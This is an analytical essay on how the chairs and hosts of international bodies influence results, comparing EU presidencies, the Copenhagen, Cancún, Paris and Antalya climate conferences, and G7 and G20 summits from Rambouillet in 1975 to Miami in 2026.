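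Häge's review covers two studies of spending, whose findings are harder to explain away. Aksoy (2010) found that states presiding during budget negotiations received a higher share of EU transfers, and Carnegie and Marinov (2017) found that presiding states channelled more development aid to their former colonies. A budget has a deadline, so a presidency has less freedom to postpone the decision. Häge finds it puzzling that other members allow such visible gains.

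Case studies mostly find that rotating chairs have little influence on texts. The main exceptions are Germany in 1999, when the outcome of talks on agricultural reform closely matched the German position paper, and France in 2000, when the presidency's "compromise proposals" for the Treaty of Nice largely reflected French views. Both are large states, so it is hard to separate the influence of the chair from that of the country holding it.

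Presiding at the right moment probably brings a state some extra gains, but nobody has shown how much of these gains comes from control of the text. The data are also old. Arregui and Thomson suggested in 2009 that the presidency's influence may have declined after ten states joined the EU in 2004.

### The Security Council and the G20

The UN Security Council's presidency rotates monthly among members in English alphabetical order. The president convenes meetings, sets the provisional agenda and decides whether members meet in public or in private. However, France, the United Kingdom and the United States draft most of the important resolutions, and a majority can force an item onto the agenda over the president's objection.

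*Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, a conference paper by Finke, estimated members' positions from their speeches between 1995 and 2020. Votes alone would not have worked because almost 97 percent of them are "yes". States whose speeches were close to the Council president's were more likely to vote for resolutions on acute security threats. Finke found no such effect for resolutions that take far longer to prepare than one presidency lasts, such as those setting up peacekeeping missions.

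Finke attributes this to the president keeping drafts it dislikes from reaching a vote, especially when time is short. If so, the finding is evidence of scheduling power. It shows who liked the resolutions that reached a vote, but not that the president changed their wording.

Evidence about G20 hosts is thin. *Comparing clubs* (Olsen, Zusman and colleagues, 2023) comes nearest to a test. It scored two decades of G7 and G20 environmental documents with a word list running from acknowledgement to strong commitment, and found that the G7's language was generally stronger. It also concluded that leadership connected to large events may raise ambition, on the reasoning that an event such as an Olympic Games gives the presiding country a reason to lead. But this finding doesn't separate the effect of holding the chair from the effect of having an unusually keen government.

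The rest is description or commentary, often from the host's own country. India's Institute for Competitiveness (2024) compared the New Delhi declaration with earlier ones and credited India's presidency with treating sustainability as a subject separate from economics. The South African IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) found that geopolitics and inconsistency between government departments had constrained South Africa's ambitious agenda. Romero and Patrick (2025), in *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*, argue that emerging economies used four successive presidencies to set an unprecedented agenda. That is plausible, but with four broadly like-minded hosts in a row, their influence is hard to distinguish from a general trend.

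The main difficulty is that the G20 normally produces one leaders' declaration per host per year, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the host from the effect of that year's events, even with better text analysis. They would need each country to host several times, and most have hosted only once. Häge, by contrast, could compare months within a presidency with months in other presidencies.

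### What carries over to a first summit

The host of a first summit should have more power over scheduling than any EU presidency, because it inherits no agenda, while Vaznonytė estimates that a presidency inherits about 70 percent of its own. Häge's result for environmental policy also supports this, since the chair had no measurable effect where meetings were most routine, and a first summit has no routine. The negative result for EU leaders' meetings is a reason for caution, but those meetings had to deal with whatever was urgent, while a first summit exists to discuss the subject its host picked.

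The Council's secretariat supports every presidency, which lets a small state run complicated talks. A first summit has no permanent secretariat, so the host has to supply the expertise itself. This favours governments with large and capable civil services.

Tallberg's theory implies that an EU presidency working under majority voting should have more influence over texts than a summit host, which needs consensus. The evidence for this is weak. Warntjen found no significant difference in the benefit of presiding between majority voting and unanimity, possibly because the Council often seeks consensus even when it could vote.

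EU members deal with each other repeatedly, which restrains the state holding the presidency. It also makes the other members more patient with that state, since each will have its turn. A first summit has no rotation, so its host probably drafts more boldly but has more trouble getting the draft accepted.

How far Warntjen's main result applies to summits depends on its cause. If the chair benefits from private information and an approaching deadline, a summit host should benefit too, because summits also have deadlines. If the chair benefits from finishing only the files that favour it, a summit host cannot do the same, because the summit ends on the announced date whether or not the text suits the host. The host of a first summit has to be selective earlier, when it chooses the subject and the guests.

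## Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris: three climate conferences compared

The EU studies can isolate the effect of a chair fairly well, but mostly on small things such as meeting time. The UN climate conferences allow a cruder comparison with much more at stake. In Copenhagen in 2009, nearly every government failed to agree on a new climate deal. A year later in Cancún they reached an agreement, and in Paris in 2015 they adopted a treaty. The forum, the consensus rule and the main powers stayed the same, while the host changed from Denmark to Mexico to France.

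Political scientists call this a comparison of most similar cases. The researcher rules out possible causes that the conferences had in common. Any that remain, including the way the host ran the talks, may explain why the results differed. However, other things can change along with the host. Little else had time to change in the year between Copenhagen and Cancún, but a great deal had changed by the Paris conference, six years after Copenhagen.

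At all three conferences, governments were trying to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets. The protocol required 37 developed countries to cut their emissions by 5 percent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but set no targets for later years. In Bali in 2007, governments gave themselves two years to settle what should come next.

### Copenhagen, 2009

Denmark presided over the Copenhagen conference because it had asked to, although it was Latin America's turn. Walker and Biedenkopf recount that Denmark's lead negotiator, Thomas Becker, persuaded Brazil and other developing countries to give way. In return, Denmark promised a process that did not favour rich countries and a legally binding agreement with strong financial help for poorer ones.

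The Danish government then split over how to run the talks. The climate ministry wanted to keep to the UN process, in which the parties (the states that have joined the convention) write the drafts. The prime minister's office thought, with some reason, that this was far too slow, since the draft ran to 200 pages with about 2,000 disputed options in brackets. Becker left his post in October 2009. Soon afterwards the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, announced that Denmark would aim for a "politically binding" text and leave the legal treaty for later, which broke the promise to Brazil.

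About a week before the Copenhagen conference, Danish officials discussed their own draft at a secret meeting of twenty to thirty countries. *The Guardian* published a leaked version on the second day of the conference. *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, quotes Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese chair of the main bloc of developing countries, complaining that the text treated rich and poor countries as equals. The UN's top climate official replied that it was only an informal paper, but this did little to calm critics.

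In the second week the Danes said they would put forward a compromise text, and the parties rejected it without seeing it. One experienced negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that the proposal was balanced and realistic but that nobody trusted the Danes by then. The parties also refused to let the presidency form a small group to break the deadlock. These procedural disputes took up a full day.

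Rasmussen, who had by then taken over as President of the conference, gathered about 28 leaders to write an agreement line by line. The final bargain came from an even smaller meeting between President Obama and the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China. The lost day pushed the closing session from Friday to Saturday, and most leaders had flown home before they could defend the text.

At about three in the morning, Rasmussen presented this text, the Copenhagen Accord, and proposed an hour's break so that delegations could read it. Many had never seen it. Venezuela's negotiator, Claudia Salerno, raised a point of order, which a chair must deal with at once. An open microphone picked up Rasmussen saying he would not give her one. She banged her country's nameplate on the desk until her hand bled. After some twelve hours of argument, delegates agreed only to "take note" of the Accord,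 which meant acknowledging it without adopting it.

In *How France Delivered COP21*, a policy brief from Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, Tørstad (2026) argues that the root cause of Copenhagen's problems was procedural, because the Danes chose the drafting group without the consent of the countries left out. The Copenhagen Accord still gained the declared support of 140 countries within a year. Tørstad writes that formal adoption took two more years, but states had already included the Accord's main elements in a formal decision in Cancún in December 2010.

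Denmark in effect tried to run a UN conference like an invitation-only summit. Bo Lidegaard, who led the work in the prime minister's office, came from a G20 background. According to Danish officials interviewed by Walker and Biedenkopf, he expected the United States and its allies to force China to give in and most developing countries to accept the result. A meeting of 28 leaders would be normal for a first summit, and the states left out would not be there to object. In Copenhagen, those states were taking part in the conference, and its consensus rule let each of them block the text.

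### Cancún, 2010

Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided over the Cancún conference. She assured delegates that there was no secret Mexican text, and she asked pairs of ministers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to sound out the parties. On the last night Bolivia objected to the outcome. Espinosa declared it adopted anyway, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto, and delegates applauded. The formal rules had not changed since Copenhagen, where objections from five countries had been enough to block the Accord's adoption.

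Monheim (2016), in *The 'power of process'*, compared the two conferences using first-hand observation and 55 interviews with senior negotiators, UN officials and organisers. Monheim argues that power and interests stayed largely the same between 2009 and 2010, so that changes in how the host and the UN managed the talks explain much of the difference. A summary of this research by the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics names four things organisers can do:

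- Keep the process open to all parties, so that nobody has a reason to obstruct it on procedural grounds.
- Put people in charge who know the process, and make sure the host government and the UN secretariat work together.
- Win broad acceptance for the President, who then has more freedom to take difficult decisions.
- Get negotiators to explain the interests behind their positions, so that others can look for new solutions.

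The interviews are damning about Denmark. Of Monheim's respondents, 95 percent thought the Danes had little ability to manage the talks, and 97.5 percent thought their process lacked transparency and inclusiveness. (No whole number of people makes 97.5 percent of 55, so some interviewees probably did not answer that question.)

Even so, this comparison may give Mexico too much credit. Espinosa started with an easier task than Rasmussen. Governments had already settled much of the substance in the Accord, most had since endorsed it, and few people expected a historic treaty from Cancún. A spectacular failure may also make everyone more accommodating the next time. Talks in The Hague in 2000 broke down without a deal on the rules for the Kyoto Protocol, and governments reached one the next year with the same Dutch minister, Jan Pronk, in the chair. (The United States had abandoned the protocol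 in the meantime, so interests had changed too.)

### Paris, 2015

France had years to study what had gone wrong in Copenhagen. To avoid the rivalry between ministries that Denmark had experienced, it put officials from the foreign and environment ministries into one team under Laurence Tubiana, an experienced climate negotiator. The foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, became the conference's president and averaged one round-the-world trip a month beforehand. France also appointed four travelling ambassadors, chosen for their knowledge of people and regions rather than of climate policy.

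Tørstad describes three techniques that the French used at the conference itself:

1. Bilateral listening. The presidency held short meetings with every delegation and country group throughout the two weeks, mainly to hear what they had to say. Specialists on each region kept track of each country's red lines (the points on which it would not give way) and of where it might compromise.
2. Balanced small groups. Each informal group had two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. All the main blocs took part and chose their own representatives.
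3. Daily drafts. The presidency sent out a new text each morning and revised it in light of that day's discussions. It tied changes to what parties had said, and many countries recognised their own wording in the result.

The listening sessions illustrate how a chair acquires the private information that Tallberg describes. They also required many diplomats, and Tørstad warns future hosts to budget for them.

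Walker and Biedenkopf compared the Danish and French presidencies to test their theory that parties let a chair mediate only if they trust it. They drew on official documents, insiders' accounts and 31 interviews, mostly with climate negotiators and including two members of each presidency. They began with contacts in Brussels, then interviewed people at the climate talks to avoid a purely European view. They asked open-ended questions so as not to steer the answers.

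They found that Denmark and France had tried several of the same things, with very different results.

| | Copenhagen | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Small closed meetings | Held in secret before the conference; parties later refused a small group | Used in the last days, after parties had agreed |
| The presidency's own compromise text | Rejected unseen | Accepted as the basis for work, ahead of a list of all proposals |
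| Procedure | Disputes cost a day | Parties skipped the usual opening debate and gained a day |
| Likely objectors | Rasmussen ignored their points of order | Salerno ran the talks on the preamble; Nicaragua agreed to object only after adoption |

The French process was also less open than its reputation suggests. All talks in the last two days were private, and the presidency kept some breakthroughs secret until the end. Interviewees still overwhelmingly called the process transparent. Trust in the chair seems to have affected how people judged the procedure, as well as the other way round.

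The two accounts of who wrote the text differ in emphasis. Tørstad says that France built the agreement from its consultations instead of presenting its own draft. Walker and Biedenkopf describe a "bridging text" with compromise wording from the French and the facilitators they had chosen. Both can be true if the parties supplied much of the wording and France selected from it. Several interviewees said that France chose the more ambitious of two options whenever it could. One said that countries would still have accepted a less ambitious text because nobody wanted to go home with nothing. In the five-state example, this is like the host picking 6 when any text from 3 to 6 would have passed.

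The French also had some luck at the end. After Fabius had presented the final text, US Secretary of State John Kerry telephoned to say that the United States could not accept it. It said that developed countries "shall" cut their emissions, where an earlier version had said "should", and the stronger word would have required approval from a hostile Senate. The developing countries' bloc would not agree to a change. The presidency presented "shall" as a typing error by the secretariat, and delegates accepted the correction without complaint. Delegates in Copenhagen would probably not have let Rasmussen do the same.

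### Other explanations for Paris

The United States and China published a joint declaration on climate change in November 2014, a year before Paris. This probably mattered a great deal, and Tørstad advises future hosts to get the major powers to agree before a conference starts. But great-power agreement cannot fully explain the outcome in Paris. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa all backed the Copenhagen Accord on the last day of that conference, which still did not adopt it. Before Paris, other governments had a year to get used to what the two largest emitters wanted, compared with a few hours in Copenhagen.

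A change in the type of deal also made agreement easier. Before Copenhagen, many had hoped for binding targets set from above, but from 2013 negotiators worked on the basis that each country would choose its own. States object less to targets they set themselves, so a less skilful host might also have succeeded in 2015. Dannecker and colleagues trace this approach partly to the Copenhagen Accord, which had set up a register of voluntary targets. If they are right, part of the Paris deal's design came from the failed conference in Copenhagen. In the terms of the five-state example, the parties in Paris were negotiating on an easier scale, so it is difficult to compare how far each host moved them.

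The two cases are also not independent, because governments had learned from Copenhagen, and the United States and the EU consulted far more widely before Paris. Walker and Biedenkopf reply that the memory of 2009 could also have made delegates more suspicious of another European host, so France may have had the harder job of winning trust. Both effects are plausible. The French methods may still have mattered, but the learning between the two conferences weakens any claim that France was simply a better host than Denmark, since France might have made some of the same mistakes if it had presided in 2009.

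Hindsight is a problem for any study based on interviews. People who know that a conference failed tend to remember its chair as incompetent, and after a ten-minute ovation in Paris, delegates were unlikely to call the process unfair. Tørstad cites a content analysis of government statements, in which researchers classify what each statement says and count the results. Negative assessments of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one. Written statements do not depend on memory, but a government that dislikes a deal may find it easier to attack the procedure than to admit that it does not want to cut its emissions.

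Some of the evidence is harder to explain as hindsight, because the parties were judging the chair during the talks. They refused the Danish text before they knew how the conference would end, and they accepted the French one a week before the end. So it seems safe to say that a host can wreck a deal that was within reach, or at least make it much harder to get. It is less clear how much a good host adds. Walker and Biedenkopf call a trusted chair necessary but not sufficient, and two cases cannot show even that it is necessary.

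### COP31: two governments in charge

The November 2026 conference in Antalya looked like a chance to learn what happens when two countries share a presidency, with Türkiye as formal President and Australia's Chris Bowen leading the negotiations.

Bowen wanted a cover decision, an overarching political text added to the decisions the conference has to take. He issued a first draft on 16 November and said that some earlier presidencies had left this until the last days (UNFCCC, *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations*, 2026). His team had worked through 45 submissions on behalf of more than 160 countries. So far this resembled the French method, but the French had sent out a new draft every day, and Bowen did not keep that up. After a second draft on Thursday the 19th, delegations saw only fragments until a full text appeared shortly after midnight on Sunday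 (Heath, Karp and colleagues, *How Chris Bowen blew his global climate moment*, 2026). Delegates also complained that the presidency shuttled between groups instead of bringing them together.

The draft Antalya Pact did not mention fossil fuels. The EU objected at the closing session, followed by the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change. At least 32 countries rejected the text, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). Some press reports put the number at 130, but The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) points out that roughly that many had signed a letter asking for a mention of fossil fuels. The African Group was willing to support the texts, although it objected to their weak funding promises.

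While presiding, Türkiye's Murat Kurum cut off Ghana's environment minister about a minute into her statement for the African Group, then seemed not to know how to handle the group's point of order. He was also heard over his open microphone telling the UN's climate chief to sit down. Kurum apologised, unlike Rasmussen after the comparable scene in 2009. The incident probably did not decide the outcome, since delegations arrived knowing that the pact would fail.

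Menon and Jackson (2026) oversimplify in *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* when they call COP31 in Antalya the first climate conference since Copenhagen to end without a final agreement. The presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries had agreed (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*), although it had an obvious interest in a high number and several other items failed. According to Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who once worked for the UN climate secretariat, Copenhagen failed at its core task, whereas the cover decision in Antalya was an extra on which both presidencies had staked their reputations (Carbon Brief, *Experts*, 2026).

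This time the states that wanted a stronger text blocked agreement, so the failure also does not fit the idea that the least ambitious state limits what a group can agree. They did so because countries had already agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. That commitment would stand if Antalya produced nothing, and a new text without it would have looked like a retreat. The same thing happens in the five-state example when an old text stays in force. A host drafting the first text on a subject does not face this problem.

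The shared presidency may have contributed to the failure. Delegates told Heath and colleagues that a dual presidency does not work. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group close to the developing countries' position, report that some groups took their case to the Australians and then to the Turks, and that one frustrated negotiator suggested Türkiye take over the talks. Türkiye also had its own priority, a target of meeting 35 percent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035, and was willing to trade other items for it. This probably made it harder for Australia to look neutral as a broker.

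Bowen called the disagreement over fossil fuels "unbridgeable", and it predated the shared presidency. Brazil presided alone at the 2025 conference in Belém and also failed to get a plan for moving away from fossil fuels into the final decision. Unlike in Antalya, however, countries adopted a cover decision without it. A single presidency might have managed the same in Antalya, or the EU might have decided after Belém not to give way twice. The Antalya conference also took place after the UN had confirmed that warming would exceed 1.5°C, which made a weak text harder to accept. One conference is not enough evidence to separate these explanations, and the earlier splits offer little help, because Fiji and Chile kept control of the negotiations and borrowed only a venue.

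Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to the electrification target as a voluntary pledge, according to Carbon Brief. Such pledges belong to the "action agenda" that Türkiye had kept, where a proposal needs supporters but no one can veto it. Depledge said that Kurum could fall back on that agenda, while Bowen had nothing comparable.

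## The first G7 and G20 summits and what later hosts changed

No treaty governs the G7 or the G20, so their membership and habits come from what the first hosts decided and later hosts kept. Both groups began with a single meeting that a president called during an economic crisis. Minutes, memoirs and press reports show the order of events and what each government wanted. They can't directly show what a different host would have done, though the second G7 host's decisions come close to showing it.

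### Rambouillet, 1975

The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had been finance minister until 1974, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had both belonged to a small group of finance ministers from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. The group first met in the White House library in 1973, and Japan soon joined. The ministers talked frankly, with few officials present, and Giscard wanted leaders to meet the same way.

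By 1975 the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed, oil prices had quadrupled and the rich economies were in their worst recession since the war. Giscard discussed a summit with the American, British and West German leaders in Helsinki that summer. He then invited his guests to the château of Rambouillet, near Paris, for 15 to 17 November.

Giscard first planned to invite only the five countries whose finance ministers already met as a group. He added Italy after it protested. Italy held the European Community's rotating presidency in the autumn of 1975, and its allies did not want to humiliate a government whose Communist opponents had just made large gains in regional elections. The Americans also wanted Canada, but Giscard refused, arguing that the group had to stay small and that adding another country would encourage others to ask for a seat. President Gerald Ford still attended,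 so the refusal did France little harm.

Giscard mainly wanted to discuss monetary issues. France hoped governments would return to fixed exchange rates, adjusted only occasionally. The United States wanted the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to permit floating rates, which markets set. American officials also feared that a summit on monetary issues alone would raise hopes of a deal they did not want, so they pressed for a wider agenda. The leaders ended up discussing growth, trade, energy and developing countries as well.

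Edwin Yeo of the US Treasury and Jacques de Larosière of the French Treasury settled the currency question in private before the leaders arrived. Much of their compromise was a change in wording, from "a system of stable exchange rates", which France had wanted, to "a stable system of exchange rates". Under the new wording, governments had to keep their own economies steady but could let their currencies float. A general return to fixed rates would need 85 percent of the votes in the IMF, so the United States, with about a fifth of the votes, could block it.

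In the Declaration of Rambouillet, the six leaders promised that their monetary authorities would "counter disorderly market conditions, or erratic fluctuations, in exchange rates". They also welcomed the agreement between France and the United States and left the details to an IMF meeting in Jamaica in January 1976. That meeting approved the change that made floating exchange rates legal.

France got its subject onto the agenda and into the declaration, but the substance was closer to the American position. This was largely because currencies would have kept floating without a deal, which suited Washington better than Paris. France did get a promise to act against wild swings in exchange rates, which it probably would not have got otherwise.

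### Canada arrives in Puerto Rico

The leaders at Rambouillet had not promised to meet again. Ford called a second summit in Puerto Rico for 27 and 28 June 1976, at less than a month's notice and in the middle of his election campaign. He invited Canada. Giscard had objected to including Canada, but he was now a guest and could only accept the decision or not attend.

A place at the summit did not guarantee a say in its discussions, however. At the Puerto Rico summit, the American, British, French and West German leaders met without Italy's prime minister, Aldo Moro, and discussed refusing loans to Italy if Communists entered its government. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, revealed this a few weeks later.

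The table shows what became of France's main choices.

| France's choice in 1975 | What later hosts did |
|---|---|
| Six countries, without Canada | The United States added Canada in 1976, and the seven have stayed members since |
| Nobody from the European Community's institutions | Britain let the president of the European Commission join some sessions in London in 1977, over French objections; the EU now takes part every year |
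| A single meeting | The United States called a second, and the summit became yearly |
| Exchange rates as the main subject | In Puerto Rico, leaders mostly discussed growth, inflation and loans to countries in difficulty |
| Leaders' personal representatives prepare the meeting | Every later host kept this, and these officials became the sherpas |
| No secretariat or written rules | The G7 still has neither |

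Later hosts kept much more of France's working methods than of its guest list or choice of subject. They had no reason to change methods that left them free to run their own summits. Italy, which Giscard had not planned to invite, has kept its seat for half a century.

Ford had asked for Canada to attend in 1975 and invited it at the first opportunity, so the United States would almost certainly have included Canada if it had hosted the first summit. France's refusal therefore delayed Canada's entry by seven months. There is no similar evidence about whether anyone else would have called a summit in 1975. American officials were lukewarm about the idea, so Giscard's largest effect may have been to make the meeting happen.

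### Washington, 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called for a summit on the financial crisis. France then held the EU's rotating presidency. In October he and José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, visited George W. Bush at Camp David to press for one. Sarkozy favoured enlarging the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) to include five emerging economies: Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa. That group would have excluded Australia, and its prime minister, Kevin Rudd, lobbied for the G20 instead.

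Bush chose the G20 over the G8 or a G13. "The first decision I had to make was who was coming to the meeting," he said, as Dobson (2024) quotes him in *G20 summitry beyond global governance*. Bush said he had then wondered whether so many countries, at such different stages of development, could agree on anything substantial.

Finance ministers and central bank governors from the G20 countries had been meeting since 1999, so their officials already knew one another. Bush announced the summit in late October and held it on 14 and 15 November, which left no time to negotiate a new list of invitees. Using the existing list also spared him from justifying each omission.

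That list was quite arbitrary. Dobson (2024), in *Introduction*, describes how Paul Martin, Canada's finance minister, and Larry Summers, the nominee for US Treasury Secretary, drew it up in 1999. They used some statistics, but they also wanted regional powers, and Summers had geopolitical concerns. They preferred Indonesia to Thailand, probably because it had more influence. They included Saudi Arabia, a close American ally, and left out Malaysia, which had imprisoned its finance minister. They chose Argentina over Chile, although Chile had won praise for its economic performance and its return to democracy. Nobody considered dropping any existing G7 member.

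When G20 leaders first met in Washington, it was less of a first summit than Rambouillet in that two officials had settled the membership nine years earlier. Hosts have since added only the African Union, in 2023.

Spain and the Netherlands were not on the original invitation list for the first G20 summit. Spain had one of the world's ten largest economies, and its prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, lobbied hard for an invitation. France could claim two seats, one as a member and one as holder of the EU presidency, and Sarkozy gave one to Spain. The Netherlands also joined on the European side. Spain has since attended as a permanent guest, an arrangement no host planned, while Dutch invitations have depended more on the host.

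Leaders agreed on common principles and a 47-point action plan, with the first actions due by the end of March 2009. They asked finance ministers to carry out the plan, with coordination by Brazil, Britain and South Korea, which in 2009 were the past, present and future chairs of the ministers' group. They also called for another summit by the end of April and for a larger Financial Stability Forum, a committee of regulators from mostly rich countries.

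These instructions mattered because Bush was about to leave office. Barack Obama, who had won the election ten days earlier, did not attend the summit, though the administration kept his team informed. At the London summit in April, leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, which included emerging economies, and agreed on a package worth US$1 trillion. Obama hosted the third summit, in Pittsburgh in September 2009, where leaders named the G20 their "premier forum" for economic cooperation.

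According to Dobson, several politicians have claimed credit for the leaders' G20, including Sarkozy, Barroso, Rudd and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown. Martin had campaigned for a leaders' G20 for years. With so many people pressing for a summit, one would probably have happened under another American president. Sarkozy's preference suggests that a French host would have invited about 13 countries, which might have permanently excluded Australia, Indonesia, South Korea and others.

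### Hosts add more than they remove

The early G20 summits dealt with the financial crisis, but later hosts widened the agenda almost every year. South Korea added development in 2010. Mexico held the first informal meeting of foreign ministers in 2012, although some members resisted and Russia did not even send a deputy minister. Russia set up a working group on energy in 2013. Türkiye started meetings of energy ministers in 2015, and in 2017 Germany's summit was the first to give substantial attention to migrant smuggling. Dobson (2024) shows in *Security and terrorism* that food security, energy, terrorism and internet security then recurred under hosts that had not introduced them.

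The other members can easily accept a new agenda item, but removing one annoys the government that sponsored it. Events also widened the agenda without the host's help. Leaders meeting in Antalya in 2015 issued a statement on terrorism because of recent attacks in Paris and Ankara, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the 2022 summit in Bali.

Australia tried to narrow the G20 agenda in 2014. Its prime minister, Tony Abbott, wanted the Brisbane summit to focus on growth and jobs, and argued that climate change belonged in the UN talks. In the preparatory meetings, European and American officials kept asking to include it.

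On 12 November, three days before the summit opened, the United States and China published their joint declaration on climate change. Obama then called for action in a speech at a Brisbane university and pledged US$3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. After negotiations that a European official compared with trench warfare, the leaders supported "strong and effective action to address climate change" in their communiqué, promised to work for a deal in Paris the next year and mentioned the Fund. They gave the subject one paragraph, near the end, and mostly repeated existing positions.

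Abbott kept climate change off the formal programme in Brisbane. G20 leaders instead held their first session on energy, which Dobson records as producing an action plan on energy efficiency. Abbott had less success keeping climate change out of the communiqué, although the consensus rule gave Australia a veto, as it did every other member. A host that blocks its own communiqué has to explain a failed summit, so its veto is less useful than a guest's. The theory of chairs tends to treat the host's veto as a safeguard, but Australia did not think it worth using in Brisbane.

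Australia also found that a host could not decide alone who attended. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, suggested that Vladimir Putin might not be welcome at the Brisbane summit. The foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that the G20 belonged to all its members equally and that "no one Member State can unilaterally determine its nature and character". Putin attended but left early.

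### Johannesburg, 2025

South Africa took over the G20 presidency in December 2024, after Indonesia, India and Brazil, under the theme "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability". It wanted more money for disaster recovery, debt relief for poor countries, finance for clean energy and better terms for countries that export critical minerals (the metals that batteries and electronics need). The Trump administration saw the theme as the opposite of its "America First" policy, according to SAIIA's *The US G20 Presidency*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, refused to attend the foreign ministers' meeting in February 2025. In November Donald Trump announced that no American official would attend the summit. He accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, an allegation South Africa rejects and many others dispute.

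Before the summit, the United States told South Africa that it would oppose any text presented as a G20 consensus without its agreement and would accept only a statement in the chair's own name. The leaders who attended adopted a 122-paragraph declaration anyway on 22 November, the first day of the summit, although leaders usually adopt the text at the end. Argentina refused to endorse the declaration, but South Africa recorded it as adopted.

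SAIIA concludes that a state gains no veto by excluding itself. This fits the usual meaning of consensus, since an absent state cannot object, but it goes beyond the G20's past practice. In Johannesburg the other members went ahead without the United States, whereas in Hamburg in 2017 they had written its separate position on climate change into the declaration.

When an objector is absent, a text is easier to agree on but less useful, as it was when the state at 3 was left out of the five-state example. Devex reported that more than 40 countries had confirmed attendance, including six that represented regional groups. But the leaders of China and Russia also stayed at home, and the Council on Foreign Relations described "half-empty seats at the top". On debt relief and development finance, South Africa had agreement from most of the countries that would benefit, but not from the United States,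 the largest shareholder in the IMF and the World Bank.

The United States then wanted an embassy official to receive the presidency, but South Africa refused to let its president hand over to a junior diplomat. Trump cited the refusal and the treatment of Afrikaners when he announced days later that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit.

### Miami, 2026

The United States began its G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 by promising to return the group to its "core mission" of growth. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had "whittled down the G20 back to basics". France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, also spoke of a return to original purposes. Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* points out that France meant cooperation and dialogue, while the Trump administration meant a narrow economic agenda. The purposes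 of both groups' founding meetings were defined loosely enough to support many interpretations.

In effect, the United States did what Abbott had tried to do, on a much larger scale. Two delegates told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026) that at a sherpa meeting in late June the Americans pressed to remove poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the draft declaration, and wanted it to cover immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One delegate said the Americans treated the summit as a backdrop for a photograph of Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Both delegates spoke anonymously, and neither the White House nor the State Department immediately commented.

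The narrower agenda has produced mixed results. Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* gives a useful account of the ministers' meetings:

- Energy ministers in Houston agreed on four texts, covering household access to energy, faster approval of infrastructure, water and critical minerals.
- Ministers for innovation in Chapel Hill agreed on principles for emerging technologies.
- Finance ministers in Asheville did not agree on a joint text, and the United States issued a chair's statement that recorded China's objections to several paragraphs.
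- Trade ministers in Milwaukee condemned the use of food as a weapon, but failed to agree on forced labour or on an American proposal about excess industrial capacity.

The dispute in Asheville was mainly about a single phrase, according to The News International's *China-US G20 dispute* (2026). In the chair's statement, the Americans wrote that every participant except China wanted countries to end "non-market policies" that worsen trade imbalances. Global Times' *Why have the US' proposals stalled at the G20?* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, accused Washington of exaggerating how united the others were. The chair's statement was a fallback, but the United States also used it against China, which could block a joint communiqué but could not stop the host from publishing its own account of who had disagreed.

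Members were still arguing about the leaders' declaration in early December. Marat Berdyev, Russia's envoy for the G20, said the draft was well advanced but disagreements remained, notably on trade (Вести.ru, *Посол Бердыев заявил о разногласиях по итоговой декларации саммита G20*). The United States wants the text to call for new world trade rules. Базанов and Костина (2026) report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that other members object because they think this would legitimise Trump's tariffs (*Заключить контакт*). Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) reported that sherpas were due to hold their last meeting from 10 to 12 December, before the summit on the 14th and 15th.

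The venue is one of the few things a G20 host decides alone. The leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Trump first proposed the resort for the 2020 G7 but dropped the plan after complaints that he would profit from it.

### What restrains a host inside a settled club

The G20 has no charter, so an excluded member depends on the others to defend it. Most members worried that South Africa's exclusion would damage the group's legitimacy, according to Костина (2026), in *Прошли демаршем*. They still kept attending American meetings and agreeing on texts there. Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* reported that a South African minister had complained about the G20's silence.

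Members have restrained a host before. Russia was due to host the G8 in Sochi in June 2014, but after it annexed Crimea, the other seven refused to go. They met in Brussels without Russia and have met as the G7 ever since. This worked because all seven agreed and could easily hold the meeting elsewhere. Nobody organised a similar boycott against the United States in 2026. Its guests needed American trade deals and security guarantees, and many also wanted to be present when Trump met Xi.

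Australia backed down from excluding Putin, but the United States did not back down from excluding South Africa. These two cases cannot show whether the host's power made the difference, because the targets also differed. Russia is a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and China and India spoke up for it. The outcome might have been different if Australia had tried to exclude South Africa, or if the United States had tried to exclude Russia.

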